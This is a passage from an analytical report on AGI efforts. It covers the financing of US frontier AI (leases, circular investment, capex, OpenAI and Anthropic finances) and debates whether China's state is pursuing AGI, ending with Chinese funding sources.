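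The largest obligations don't appear as debt on the balance sheet. The Irish Times' *Will the US's gigantic $3.8tn bet on AI backfire?* (2026) describes a typical arrangement, in which a technology giant signs a long lease for a data centre that a smaller developer hasn't built yet. The developer shows lenders the lease as proof of future income and borrows the construction money, so the loan appears in the developer's accounts. Two other arrangements are similar. In a take-or-pay contract, the customer pays whether or not it uses the service. In a residual value guarantee, a chipmaker promises a lender that the chips securing a loan will still be worth a stated amount later.

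Amazon, Alphabet, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle together expect to have about $800 billion of AI-related debt on their balance sheets by the end of 2026. Their other obligations come to about $3 trillion, over $1 trillion of it in leases that haven't started. Much of that is rent for buildings, which they will have to pay even if demand falls. The Fed warns that their exposure to a downturn may be "substantially larger" than their reported debts suggest.

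### Investors who are also suppliers

Many of the companies that invest in OpenAI and Anthropic also sell to them. Amazon has put at least $13 billion into Anthropic and agreed to invest up to $20 billion more, and Google has committed up to $40 billion, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026). Anthropic has promised to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon and about $114.5 billion with Google over the next seven to ten years. Each cloud company stands to receive roughly three dollars of orders for every dollar it has invested or may invest.

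The $26 billion share purchase in November followed the same pattern. Playtech's *OpenAI își crește veniturile cu 50%, dar pierde și mai mulți bani* (2026) lists the buyers named in Anthropic's filing as AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC, all of which make or rent out something Anthropic needs. OpenAI's $122 billion round included pledges of up to $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion each from Nvidia and the Japanese investor SoftBank.

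Critics call this circular finance. A supplier that funds its own customer can make demand look stronger than it is, because part of its sales comes from its own money. But the practice is also an ordinary way of sharing risk. A chipmaker that believes in a customer may accept shares instead of a quick profit, and it does deliver the chips. Whether demand is as strong as it looks depends on how much of the customer's income comes from outside these deals.

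Investors sometimes provide computing time, in the form of cloud credits, instead of cash, as Microsoft did for OpenAI. In 2025, the latest year with detailed accounts, OpenAI paid Microsoft $17.2 billion, about half of its total spending, according to 赵 (2026), in *OpenAI去年烧钱340亿美元，预计净亏损385亿，亏损额同比扩大近8倍*. OpenAI's operating loss that year was $20.9 billion, or about $8 billion without share-based pay, Microsoft's credits and other non-cash items, so the credits were worth at most about $13 billion.

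Foreign governments invest too. Singapore's sovereign fund GIC co-led Anthropic's $30 billion funding round in February 2026, and MGX, an Abu Dhabi state-backed fund, took part. Companies usually announce the size of a round but not each investor's share, so any total for sovereign money would be a guess.

### Stargate

OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and MGX announced the Stargate project at the White House in January 2025. SoftBank is responsible for the finances and OpenAI for operations. The partners said they would invest $100 billion immediately and up to $500 billion by 2029. President Trump offered to help them get electricity, but the project had no federal funding. Its first campus is in Abilene, Texas, and in September 2025 the partners named five more sites, bringing the planned capacity to nearly seven gigawatts.

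The partners have to raise the $500 billion site by site from the sources described above, and a site that loses its tenant or lender may never be built. *Once Upon A Time, AI's Circular Finance Was Called Fraud* (Whalen, 2026), a hostile opinion column that cites the Wall Street Journal, reports that SoftBank wrote off $3.7 billion in November after cancelling orders for gas turbines that it had placed before its data centre plans were final. Elon Musk called this a default, which SoftBank denied. It is unclear whether any of the turbines were for Stargate.

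### What the hyperscalers spend

*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) tracks the four largest spenders every quarter. Fitzgerald is a technology investor and was not involved in the 2020 survey of AGI projects. The 2026 columns below use his figures, and the 2025 column is rounded from the companies' own reports.

| Company | Spent in 2025 ($bn) | 2026 plan as of January ($bn) | 2026 plan as of October ($bn) |
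|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | about 130 | 200 | 220 |
| Google | 91 | 175–185 | 195–205 |
| Microsoft | 118 | 140 or more (estimate) | 170 |
| Meta | 72 | 115–135 | 135–145 |
| **Total** | **about 410** | **640 or more** | **720–740** |

By the end of September, the four had spent over $515 billion of the total they planned for the year. That leaves $205 billion to $225 billion for the last quarter, about what they spent in the third.

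Published totals for 2026 differ mainly because of their dates. A figure of about $650 billion is usually based on plans from January and February, and $725 billion on plans published after the first-quarter results. Some writers use the middle of each company's spending range and others use the top. Microsoft's financial year ends in June, so a calendar-year figure has to combine parts of two financial years. Including Oracle, which planned to spend about $50 billion in the year to May 2026, takes the total well past $750 billion. All of these totals include some spending that has little to do with AI, such as Amazon's warehouses.

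The four companies' plans amount to about 2.3% of US economic output, which is roughly $32 trillion a year. Epoch AI counts AI spending by all companies worldwide, and expects it to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, equal to 3% of US output. These percentages don't measure how much the spending adds to the American economy, because some of the data centres are abroad and much of the equipment is imported.

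The four companies have so far given only general indications of their spending for 2027. Bank of America expects the hyperscalers to spend as much as $1,163 billion that year, $163 billion more than their operating cash flow, LaC News24 reports. Lenders and shareholders would then have to provide about 14% of the money.

With that cash flow, the United States passes the affordability test. Even if the entry price quadrupled from $12 billion to $48 billion a year by late 2027, it would be less than 5% of the hyperscalers' operating cash flow, far below the one-fifth limit. It is harder to judge whether the leaders can keep spending many times the entry price, as they do now.

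### What the country supplies

The companies couldn't raise such sums everywhere. No other country's investors have bought shares in AI companies on the scale that US investors have. Anthropic sold its first public shares at $83 on 18 November, and they closed the next day at just over $97, while American stock indexes were at seven-month lows (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). The $81.3 billion it raised would pay the entry price for almost seven years. SpaceX had raised $75 billion in June (CBS News, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*), and Meta wants to raise up to $95 billion from new shares.

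American AI developers have a large home market of early customers. More than half of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, each spent at least $100,000 with Anthropic in the year to September, according to *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026).

Public money paid for some of the science behind AI long before there was a market for it. The US Air Force and the National Science Foundation supported Andrew Barto and Richard Sutton's work at the University of Massachusetts in the 1980s. That work contributed much to reinforcement learning, which is now the second stage of training a frontier model.

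Tax law helps companies that build data centres. Since 2025, a company has been able to deduct the full price of new servers from its taxable profit in the year it starts using them. On $30 billion of servers, roughly what a gigawatt of capacity needs, the deduction cuts that year's federal tax by $6.3 billion at the 21% rate. Under the ordinary rules, the company would save the same amount over about five years. If it can earn 8% a year on its money, getting the savings early is worth about $0.9 billion, or 3% of the price of the servers. The rule helps Google and Meta more than OpenAI, which has no taxable profit to deduct from. Most states add their own incentives, typically by charging no sales tax on data centre equipment.

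The federal government has also tried to make land and permits easier to get. Trump's July 2025 order on permits covers data centres that need more than 100 megawatts, and the Department of Energy offered sites at four of its properties, including Oak Ridge in Tennessee. But states, counties and utilities still make most of the decisions a builder needs, and they answer to local voters. Concern about AI was a central issue in the November midterm elections, according to Schroeder.

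### What OpenAI and Anthropic earn and owe

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue in 2025 | $13.1 billion | $4.6 billion |
| Revenue in the third quarter of 2026 | about $10 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Operating loss in 2025 | $20.9 billion | $8.1 billion |
| Operating loss in the third quarter of 2026 | $10.9 billion | $0.6 billion |
| Planned or promised spending on computing | about $600 billion by 2030 | $500 billion to $807 billion over ten years |

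PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) gives the third-quarter results. OpenAI's results came from an investor presentation, so they are less certain than the numbers in Anthropic's public filing. OpenAI's $600 billion figure is a target it reportedly gave investors in February, down from the $1.4 trillion of commitments Sam Altman had mentioned a few months earlier.

Both companies spend far more than the entry price. OpenAI's operating loss in a single quarter was almost enough to cover that price for a year. The company expects to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026 and another $40 billion in 2027, according to a report by The Information cited in Reuters' *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026).

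OpenAI can probably survive that. It began 2026 with roughly $25 billion in cash and then raised $122 billion. In November it added $11 billion, the first part of a round of up to $20 billion that values it at $1.25 trillion, according to Sostav's *Выручка OpenAI в третьем квартале составила $10 млрд* (2026). That valuation was lower than OpenAI had first wanted. After two years of losses, it would have about $73 billion at the end of 2027 if its investors pay everything they pledged, though some of Amazon's money is conditional.

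Anthropic is nearly breaking even, so its risk comes from what it has promised to buy. The lower figure in the table covers agreements with six partners, and the higher one is a New York Times tally that includes deals whose cost depends on how much capacity the supplier delivers, as The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) explains. Spread evenly over ten years, the agreements would cost $50 billion to $81 billion a year. Compute and infrastructure took 55% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. To keep that proportion, it would need $91 billion to $147 billion in yearly revenue, compared with $68 billion at the last quarter's rate.

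### The case that revenue will catch up

Anthropic's results are the best evidence for this view. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was 14 times that of a year earlier, while its compute costs nearly quadrupled. In the first half of 2025, compute had cost twice the company's revenue. Anthropic made its first operating profit, of nearly $1 billion, in the second quarter of 2026, as Hindustan Times reports, before returning to a small loss. For every $100 its customers spent a year ago, the same group now spends about $900, even counting those who left.

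OpenAI is further behind, but its losses are also shrinking relative to revenue. Its adjusted operating loss fell from $1.50 to $1.09 per dollar of revenue in one quarter. It expects revenue to triple to $105 billion in 2027.

The cloud companies also have customers outside the circle. Microsoft's cloud business, Azure, grew by 48% in the third quarter, according to LaC News24. Unlike the telecoms companies of the 1990s, which borrowed heavily to lay fibre-optic cable ahead of demand, the cloud companies had large profits before they began building. The Fed notes that their cash flows reduced their need to borrow, at least until this year.

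### The case that it is a bubble

A company can take more than a year to earn back the cost of its data centres, but it has to do so before the chips wear out or become obsolete. In the worked example, owning and running a one-gigawatt site for a year cost about 22 cents for each dollar of the purchase price. At that rate, the $730 billion that the four companies are spending in 2026 commits them to about $160 billion a year in costs for the next five years. Spending at the level Bank of America estimates for 2027 would add another $260 billion a year.

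OpenAI and Anthropic together pay perhaps $90 billion a year for computing, and part of that comes from investors rather than sales. Advertising and other cloud customers have to cover the rest of the capital expenditure. The comparison is rough because some of that expenditure isn't for AI, but it shows how much faster revenue has to grow if spending keeps rising.

OpenAI's reporting has given investors a reason to doubt the forecasts. In October it reported annualized revenue of about $50 billion, some $20 billion less than it had told investors a month earlier, according to Dir.bg's *OpenAI губи над 10 млрд. долара за тримесечие въпреки рекордните приходи* (2026). The lower figure fits the quarterly results much better.

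The weakest companies are those that borrow to build data centres and rent them out. CoreWeave made $207 million in operating income in the third quarter and owed $846 million in net interest, according to IBTimes UK's *'I Tried to Warn You All'* (2026). HeadTopics' *AI Debt Selloff Highlights Risks in Data Center Projects*, a repost of the Reuters analysis, reports that the yield on CoreWeave's unsecured bonds has risen to about 17.5%, roughly what it would have to pay on new ones. Over three months, the extra interest lenders want above government debt rose by 1.78 percentage points for Oracle, but by only 0.15 points for Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft.

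Economists disagree about how much damage a crash would do. Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh of Columbia Business School estimates that an immediate collapse would cause losses of about $50 billion on data centre loans, according to Flash.gr's *Γιατί αν σκάσει η επενδυτική «φούσκα» της Τεχνητής Νοημοσύνης μπορεί να «γονατίσει»*, a summary of a Wall Street Journal analysis. Jason Furman of Harvard thinks even a large fall in share prices and a halt to construction wouldn't necessarily cause a recession, partly because so much of the equipment is imported. However, the largest American bank groups have close to $1 trillion of exposure to technology firms, data centre developers, their financing vehicles and utilities, according to Mint's *AI stocks face correction risk as US Fed flags Big Tech debt* (2026).

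The railways and the early internet remained useful after investors lost money on them, and optimists expect the same of AI. The comparison holds only partly, because rails last for decades and AI chips perhaps five years. After a crash, though, buildings and power connections would remain useful, and chips would become cheaper to rent. Google and Meta could keep funding their AGI work from advertising profits. OpenAI would have to cut its costs drastically or find a rich owner to continue. A crash would therefore probably leave fewer American companies pursuing AGI, and at a slower pace, but still more than one.

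### How long computing can keep growing

Growth could slow even if there is no crash. Epoch AI argues that because OpenAI and Anthropic used only 15% to 20% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025, they can grow faster than the industry for a while by renting chips that would otherwise have gone to others.

Suppose the two have 20% of the total and quadruple their compute every year, while the world's stock triples. Their share then grows by a third each year:

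share after n years = 20% × (4/3)<sup>n</sup>

It doubles in about two and a half years and reaches 84% after five. In the sixth year it would pass 100%, so by then their growth has to slow to match growth in the world's supply. If other frontier developers are growing as fast, the limit comes sooner.

After that, quadrupling requires the whole industry to make four times as much computing power each year. Chips do about 30% more work per dollar every year, so spending would have to roughly triple annually (4 ÷ 1.3). Starting from $1 trillion, it would pass $9 trillion after two years, more than a quarter of US output today. Epoch AI concludes that this could happen only if AI made the economy grow dramatically faster. Even without that growth, it doesn't expect progress to stop, because companies that spend the same amount every year still add to their stock of chips, and each new generation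 does more work per dollar.

### Power and memory

Companies may run short of data centre capacity and power before they run short of money. Microsoft cut its 2026 spending plan by $5 billion in October because other companies were late delivering data centre capacity, according to Fitzgerald. Queues for grid connections and gas turbines are also delaying new sites.

Shortages of parts such as high-bandwidth memory also raise prices, so some of the growth in the hyperscalers' capital expenditure does not add computing capacity. When Meta raised its 2026 spending plan in April, it cited higher component prices as the main reason.

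Delays also make debt harder to carry. A developer starts paying interest when it borrows but usually earns no rent until the site is running. CoreWeave now plans to borrow against its Nvidia chips at 7% to 7.5% and to avoid new unsecured debt through 2027. Even at that lower rate, $10 billion of such loans would cost at least $700 million in interest for each year a finished data centre went without power.

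## China: whether the state is aiming at AGI

In the United States, companies chose AGI as their goal and the government helps them. The Chinese government's position on AGI is harder to establish. The government sets out its aims in five-year plans for the whole economy, but specialists read the same documents and reach opposite conclusions about whether it is pursuing AGI.

In October 2025, the Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* argued that China has combined frontier research and everyday use of AI in one state-directed project, making the race to AGI "a contest between political systems". Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, disagrees. He told a committee of Congress in April 2026 that "the goal of Chinese policymakers is not to achieve AGI" (*Testimony of Kyle I. Chan*, 2026). He thinks they want AI to make many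 industries and public services more productive.

### Twelve characters in a five-year plan

China's legislature approved the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026–2030) on 12 March 2026. It includes the clause 探索通用人工智能发展路径, roughly "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", at the end of a sentence that encourages work on AI agents, robots and other technologies. The consultancy Trivium China, in *What China's 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance*, calls it the first explicit reference to AGI in a major national policy document. The legislature changed other passages of the draft but not this clause, which reads the same in NPC Observer's *15th Five Year Plan Draft* (2026) and in the final text posted by PolyU, a Hong Kong university.

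*China declares AGI development to be a part of 5 year plan*, a LessWrong forum post, complains that AGI got less than half a sentence in a 140-page document. A commenter replied that a five-year plan counts for more than other policy papers, because the promotion of provincial leaders usually depends on its priorities. That is a good reason to take short clauses seriously, but officials can only pursue a target they can measure, and the word "explore" doesn't set one.

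The verb is also weaker than others in the plan. The government promises "extraordinary measures" and "decisive breakthroughs" in computer chips, machine tools, scientific instruments, basic software, advanced materials and biomanufacturing. AI models aren't on that list, although some coverage, including MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026), linked the "extraordinary measures" to AI as a whole. Trivium China suggests Beijing may doubt that scaling up today's models is the only route to general AI, or may not want to tie national strategy to a disputed concept.

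Most commentators overlook a second mention of general intelligence. In a box on frontier science, under brain research, the government promises to "build a brain-inspired general intelligence system". "Build" is much firmer than "explore", but the promise comes at the end of an item that is mostly about understanding the brain and treating its diseases. The same box has a separate item on AI, which covers chips, software, model design, data and safety but not general intelligence.

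### Does the phrase mean AGI?

The Chinese phrase 通用人工智能 can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI. Its first two characters, 通用 (*tongyong*), mean "for many uses", as opposed to 专用 (*zhuanyong*), "for one purpose". Chinese researchers use the phrase for human-level AI, but others use it for any model that can do many kinds of tasks, such as a chatbot.

For example, China Electronics News (2024), a trade newspaper, wrote that AI had already entered the *tongyong* stage, "represented by large models". It must have meant general-purpose AI, since it wasn't claiming that machines had caught up with people. The presentation by CCID (2025), a Chinese research institute for the electronics industry, likewise uses the phrase for the industry that makes today's large models.

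Two contributors to DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of expert comments on the Five-Year Plan, translate the clause differently. Johanna Costigan, a writer on China, prefers "general-purpose AI", because the Chinese term describes how widely people can use a system, while American definitions of AGI stress human-like intelligence. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society reads it as AGI. The choice changes the meaning of each passage:

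| Passage | If the phrase means AGI | If it means general-purpose AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 AI plan: mathematical models and theories of data-driven general AI | Study the theory of human-level machines | Study methods that work for many tasks |
| 2026 plan: development paths for general AI | Look for routes to a machine that doesn't exist yet | Work out how today's broad models should develop |
| 2026 plan: a brain-inspired general intelligence system | Build a machine with the brain's range of abilities | Build a brain-like system for more than one task |

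The 2017 passage comes from the New Generation AI Development Plan of the State Council, China's cabinet. The Jamestown Foundation cites it as evidence that the leadership has included AGI in its frontier ambitions from the start. But the phrase describes a research topic in either translation. Near the beginning of the Chinese text, the State Council names AI's main lines of development, such as learning from big data, cooperation between people and machines, and autonomous systems, and AGI isn't among them. The plan also set targets that a country could reach without building AGI. The OECD's summary, *National New Generation AI Plan*, lists them as matching competitors by 2020, leading in some fields by 2025 and making China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, with a core industry worth 1 trillion yuan.

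The 2026 clause is harder to interpret. In the next sentence, the government promises to develop *tongyong* large models alongside models for particular industries, so there the word clearly means "not limited to one industry". It would be odd to send researchers looking for general-purpose AI in one sentence and promote its use in the next, which supports the AGI reading. But the Chinese grammar also allows "paths along which general AI should develop", which makes sense if general-purpose AI already exists. EUCLERA's *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, an English translation from a project on Chinese legal reform, hides this ambiguity with the phrase "actively exploring pathways towards general AI", in which "actively" and "towards" are additions to the Chinese.

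This most likely means AI that is more capable than today's models, but not necessarily as capable as people. The brain-research item is closer to AGI because it takes the human brain as its model.

### The case that the state is aiming at AGI

In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top policymaking body, told officials to pay attention to the development of *tongyong* AI. The next month the city of Beijing issued measures to promote it, with help for developers who needed computing power and data. The city treated large models as the main example of the technology, which suggests that *tongyong* meant "general-purpose", but it also told researchers to look for new routes through robots and brain-inspired systems.

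The name of the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI) is less ambiguous, because its founder, Zhu Songchun, uses the term to mean human-like intelligence. Zhu returned to China from the University of California, Los Angeles, in 2020 to set it up. According to BIGAI's July 2026 brochure, the institute has run a state key laboratory with Peking University since 2023, and the Ministry of Education supports a programme that Zhu started to train AGI specialists. In 2023 Zhu proposed that China treat AGI like its nuclear bomb and satellite programmes of the 1960s, and the American commission on China later asked Congress to take roughly the same approach.

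BIGAI's best-known product is Tong Tong, a simulated little girl who lives in a virtual home and chooses her own tasks. The institute presented her in 2024 as the world's first "general intelligent agent", and the city government mentioned her in its annual work report. Zhu believes that a machine should learn as a child does, from few examples and many tasks, and he criticises relying on ever more data. BIGAI is strong evidence that the Chinese state pays for work on AGI. It doesn't show that the state is close to achieving AGI, because the institute hasn't produced a model that competes with those of the leading companies.

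The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) competed with leading AI developers for a time. The science ministry and the Beijing city government backed its founding in 2018, and in 2021 it released Wu Dao 2.0, a model with 1.75 trillion parameters. That was ten times as many as OpenAI's GPT-3, although Wu Dao used only part of them for each token. Tang Jie, who led the project, also co-founded Zhipu, now one of China's main developers. Companies have since taken over the most expensive training, and BAAI, a state laboratory, has fallen behind the industry it helped start.

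Some Chinese scientists want to reach AGI through embodied AI, meaning AI in robots, drones and other physical agents. Supporters think that physical experience teaches cause and effect better than text does. A robot that pushes a cup off a table, for example, can compare what happened with what it expected and use the difference to improve its next prediction. *China's Embodied AI* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), documents state support for the idea and concludes that China is pursuing embodied AI both for commercial reasons and as a path to AGI.

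The motives of building AGI and strengthening manufacturing are hard to separate. Local governments help run laboratories where people operate robots to produce training data, and the Chinese company Unitree made more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Chan cites both facts as evidence that China wants to use its strength in manufacturing. A government that cared only about factories would probably pay for the same laboratories.

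### The case that it isn't

The State Council's main policy on using AI is "AI Plus". *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative*, issued in August 2025, calls for more than 70% of people and businesses to use new smart devices, AI agents and similar products by 2027, and more than 90% by 2030. China could meet both targets with the models it already has, though the State Council also encourages research on several approaches to AI.

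China's leader, Xi Jinping, likewise told the Politburo in April 2025 that AI development should be self-reliant and oriented towards applications. AI appears 52 times in the new Five-Year Plan, up from six in the previous one, according to the economist Martin Chorzempa in DigiChina's forum. The increase mostly reflects AI Plus, which has its own section on science, industry, consumption, public services, government and international cooperation. The government's work report for 2026, which sets the priorities for a single year, doesn't mention AGI. In *China's next five-year bet on AI*, Arcesati also sees the Five-Year Plan as built around self-reliance and the spread of AI through the economy.

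Beijing's chip policy is better evidence of its aims. After Washington relaxed its controls on Nvidia's H200 chips, Beijing restricted their import to protect China's own chip industry, according to Chan's *China is running multiple AI races* (Brookings, 2026). A government in a hurry to reach AGI would probably have let its best developers buy as many as they could.

The strongest argument that Beijing is pursuing AGI is that it is planning for a longer race. A country that depends on its rival's chips can lose access to them at any time, and Chan himself compares China's chip programme to the Manhattan Project. The Jamestown Foundation would add that wide use of AI gives developers income, data and experience, which they can put towards AGI. That is true, but if building robots, subsidising chips and putting chatbots in hospitals all count as pursuing AGI, the claim becomes almost impossible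 to disprove.

China's modest official aims may also reflect limited resources. Chan attributes the focus on efficiency and adoption partly to policy and partly to shortages of computing power and capital. If the shortages are the main reason, Beijing could become more ambitious once Chinese factories make enough good chips. The public documents don't show which reason matters more.

### What the companies want

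Chinese company leaders talk about AGI less than American ones do, but the exceptions run some of the country's most important developers. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told the Chinese technology outlet 36Kr in 2024 that his company's goal was AGI. He said this was why DeepSeek designed new kinds of model instead of copying the design of Meta's open-weight Llama, which would have been quicker if the company had only wanted to sell applications.

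DeepSeek's work fits his claim. A standard language model compares each new token with all the tokens before it, so long documents take a lot of computing power to process. DeepSeek's sparse attention compares each new token only with the earlier ones most likely to matter. Chan reports that the V3.2 model, which uses this method, nearly matched GPT-5 and Gemini 3 on complex reasoning, probably with far less computing power.

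Part of that performance may have come from distilling American models, which means collecting their answers and training another model on them. Anthropic has accused three Chinese laboratories, including DeepSeek, of doing this on a large scale. Distillation helps a developer catch up, but it can't supply abilities that no existing model has. Chan thinks it explains only part of the progress, because Chinese laboratories also publish methods that American researchers recognise as original.

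Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, went further in September 2025, calling AGI a certainty and only the starting point for superintelligence. He was speaking at the company's cloud conference, and Alibaba, which rents out computers, benefits when customers expect AI to need more of them. Still, Alibaba trains its own Qwen models, and one of them was the best Chinese model on Epoch AI's index at the end of 2025.

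Other companies differ on whether to pursue AGI. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, set up a team called Seed Edge in early 2025 for long-term AGI research, and Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, also describes AGI as his goal. Baidu's Robin Li said in 2024 that AGI was more than ten years away and urged developers to build useful applications. Kai-Fu Lee's start-up, 01.AI, stopped pre-training very large models around the beginning of 2025 because of the cost.

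The companies set these goals themselves. According to Charles Sun of Yale in DigiChina's forum, the state doesn't direct firms to build particular models but uses incentives to make the options it prefers the cheapest. For instance, the finance ministry has proposed a 20% price advantage for domestic products when public bodies compare bids. Zhipu adapted its models to Chinese chips because public customers increasingly expect models to run on them. The government also promises leading companies more freedom to choose their technical approach in the new Five-Year Plan, even in state-funded projects.

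### What evidence would settle the dispute

The best evidence that the state is pursuing AGI would be a very large group of chips that the government reserved for training frontier models. In the Five-Year Plan, the government promises only feasibility studies for "ultra-large-scale" computing clusters. It makes firmer commitments to a national network that would connect existing data centres and move work to those with spare capacity, and to cheaper computing for small firms. Spreading chips among many users suits a government that wants wide adoption, but training a frontier model requires concentrating them in a few places. If Beijing builds a giant cluster, the important question will be who gets to use it, and for how long.

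A budget for AGI with a deadline would also be strong evidence, as would an order telling companies what to train. If provincial leaders' promotions depended on the abilities of models trained in their provinces, rather than on how many local firms use AI, that would show that the state's priorities had changed. So would a decision to let the leading laboratories import all the foreign chips they want, even if this hurt Chinese chipmakers.

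A secret military programme might leave little public trace, although a gigawatt data centre would be hard to hide from satellites. Until evidence of such a programme appears, it is more accurate to say that the Chinese state funds AGI research and keeps the option open than that it has made AGI a national goal.

### The verdict

1. Does anyone there aim at AGI? Yes. DeepSeek, Alibaba, ByteDance and Moonshot do, and so does the state-backed BIGAI. The central government has promised to explore the subject, but its measurable targets concern the use of AI.
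2. Does anyone there train models near the frontier? Yes. The best Chinese model was about eight months behind at the end of 2025, within the one-year limit.
3. Is anyone spending money on it, or only announcing money? Companies are spending it. Alibaba alone invested about 120 billion yuan ($17 billion) in AI and cloud infrastructure in the year to September 2025. That is more than the entry price, although much of the equipment serves cloud customers.
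4. Who controls the work? Domestic companies, mostly private ones, choose what to train. The state has more power over them than Washington has over OpenAI or Google. It approves chatbots before their public release and decides which chips companies may import, and state-backed funds hold small stakes with special rights in units of ByteDance and Alibaba. It has used these powers mainly to control content and protect Chinese industry, with no public sign so far that it has ordered anyone to build AGI.

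| Country | Who aims at AGI | Lag of best home-trained model | Money spent | Who controls the work | Verdict and date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | DeepSeek, Alibaba, ByteDance, Moonshot and BIGAI | About 8 months (end of 2025) | Alibaba alone: about $17 billion on AI and cloud infrastructure in the year to September 2025 | Domestic companies, under strong state influence | Pursuing AGI in the full sense, through companies; the state funds research on it but hasn't made it a national goal (December 2026) |

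## China: how the work is paid for and what chip controls cost it

Profits from shopping, games and advertising pay for most of China's frontier AI work, much as advertising pays for Google's and Meta's. Independent developers rely on investors, and the state contributes investment funds and cheap computing and electricity. Together, these sources provide far less than American companies spend. Chinese companies have also had money they couldn't spend because the American or Chinese government wouldn't let them buy the chips they wanted.

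### What the internet companies spend

| Company | Capital expenditure | In dollars | Spent or planned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 50.5 billion yuan, July to September 2026 | $7.5 billion | Spent |
| Tencent | nearly 80 billion yuan, 2025 | about $11 billion | Spent |
| ByteDance | 160 billion yuan, 2026 | about $23 billion | Planned, according to the Financial Times in December 2025 |

Alibaba's capital spending rose 60% in a year, but part of the increase went on higher prices rather than extra computing. Eastmoney's *阿里巴巴：截至2026年9月30日止季度 资本支出504.77亿元* (2026) lists more expensive chip components among the company's reasons for the rise. In the quarter ending 30 September 2026, Alibaba's free cash flow, the cash from its operations minus its investment, was negative 34.5 billion yuan, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba tops revenue estimates on AI cloud growth*. Its operations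 therefore brought in roughly 16 billion yuan, less than a third of what it invested. Alibaba had begun selling $10 billion of new shares in August to help pay for data centres.

Alibaba also plans more than 20 gigawatts of data centres by 2032. At the American price of $44 billion per gigawatt, that would cost about $880 billion, so the plan is a poor guide to what the company will spend. Its AI products brought in 17.9 billion yuan ($2.7 billion) in the quarter, according to Asianet Newsable's *BABA Stock Edges Lower Premarket After Q2 Earnings*. That was about a sixth of Anthropic's revenue over the same months.

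Tencent and ByteDance are richer. Tencent's operations generated about $36 billion of cash in 2024, and Bloomberg reported in December 2025 that ByteDance was heading for a profit of about $50 billion that year. The $12 billion entry price is about 14% of the two figures combined, below the one-fifth limit, so China passes the affordability test. If the price tripled, it would be over 40%.

### DeepSeek, the start-ups and the stock market

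DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a hedge fund co-founded by Liang Wenfeng that trades shares using computer models. High-Flyer bought about 10,000 Nvidia chips before the 2022 export controls and paid for DeepSeek's research, so Liang had no outside shareholders asking for revenue. Bloomberg put the fund's 2025 income at roughly $700 million, about 6% of the entry price. DeepSeek needs more than that to keep up with the leaders, and The Information reported in April 2026 that it was talking to outside investors for the first time.

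Zhipu and another developer, MiniMax, sold shares in Hong Kong in January 2026 and together raised about $1.2 billion, enough to cover five weeks at the entry price. Anthropic raised nearly 70 times as much in its own sale. Chinese chip designers have also turned to the stock market, and Alibaba's chip unit, T-Head, filed confidentially for a Hong Kong listing in November.

Sales don't fill the gap. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms together earn about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from AI.

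### How a state investment fund works

A Chinese government guidance fund uses public money to attract other people's money into industries the government favours. Most follow the same steps:

1. A ministry, province or city puts up part of the capital. State-owned companies, banks or insurers add more.
2. The fund buys shares in companies, or puts its money into smaller funds whose managers must find further investors.
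3. The government often wants something local in return, such as a factory or a regional office.
4. The fund sells its shares when a company lists or finds a buyer. Some governments give up part of their profit to attract private partners.

Zhipu raised about 1.8 billion yuan in March 2025 from investors linked to the cities of Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu. Unlike most American venture capitalists, such investors may care which city a developer's office is in.

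The largest fund, the third phase of the National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund (the "Big Fund"), is for chips and has had a registered capital of 344 billion yuan ($47.5 billion) since 2024. In January 2025 it helped set up a 60-billion-yuan national AI fund, so adding the two together counts some of the money twice. In December 2025 the central government launched a venture capital fund with 100 billion yuan of its own money. It hopes the fund will draw in nearly a trillion yuan over 20 years, an average of about 50 billion yuan ($7 billion) a year, most of it from other investors.

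American venture capital figures usually count completed deals, whereas a guidance fund's headline size is a target that its backers pay in over years. Some Chinese funds also make a company or its founder promise to buy back the shares if the company doesn't go public in time, which makes the investment partly a loan. China's private investment total may already include money from state-backed investors, so adding state funds to it risks counting that money twice. The Big Fund could cover the entry price for nearly four years, but its money is meant for building chip factories, not training models.

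### Cheap computing and cheap power

Cities hand out vouchers that pay part of a company's bill for renting computing power. Shanghai promised 600 million yuan ($84 million) of them in July 2025. The vouchers help a start-up with a small model, but Shanghai's total is less than 1% of the entry price.

Provinces such as Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia have cut electricity bills by up to half for data centres that use Chinese chips, the Financial Times reported in November 2025. This lowers the price to about 5.6 cents per kilowatt-hour. Using a gigawatt all year at that price costs $0.49 billion, against $0.73 billion in the American example. But Chinese chips need about two and a half times as much power for the same work, so the electricity for that work costs about $1.2 billion even with the subsidy.

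### The terms for H200 chips

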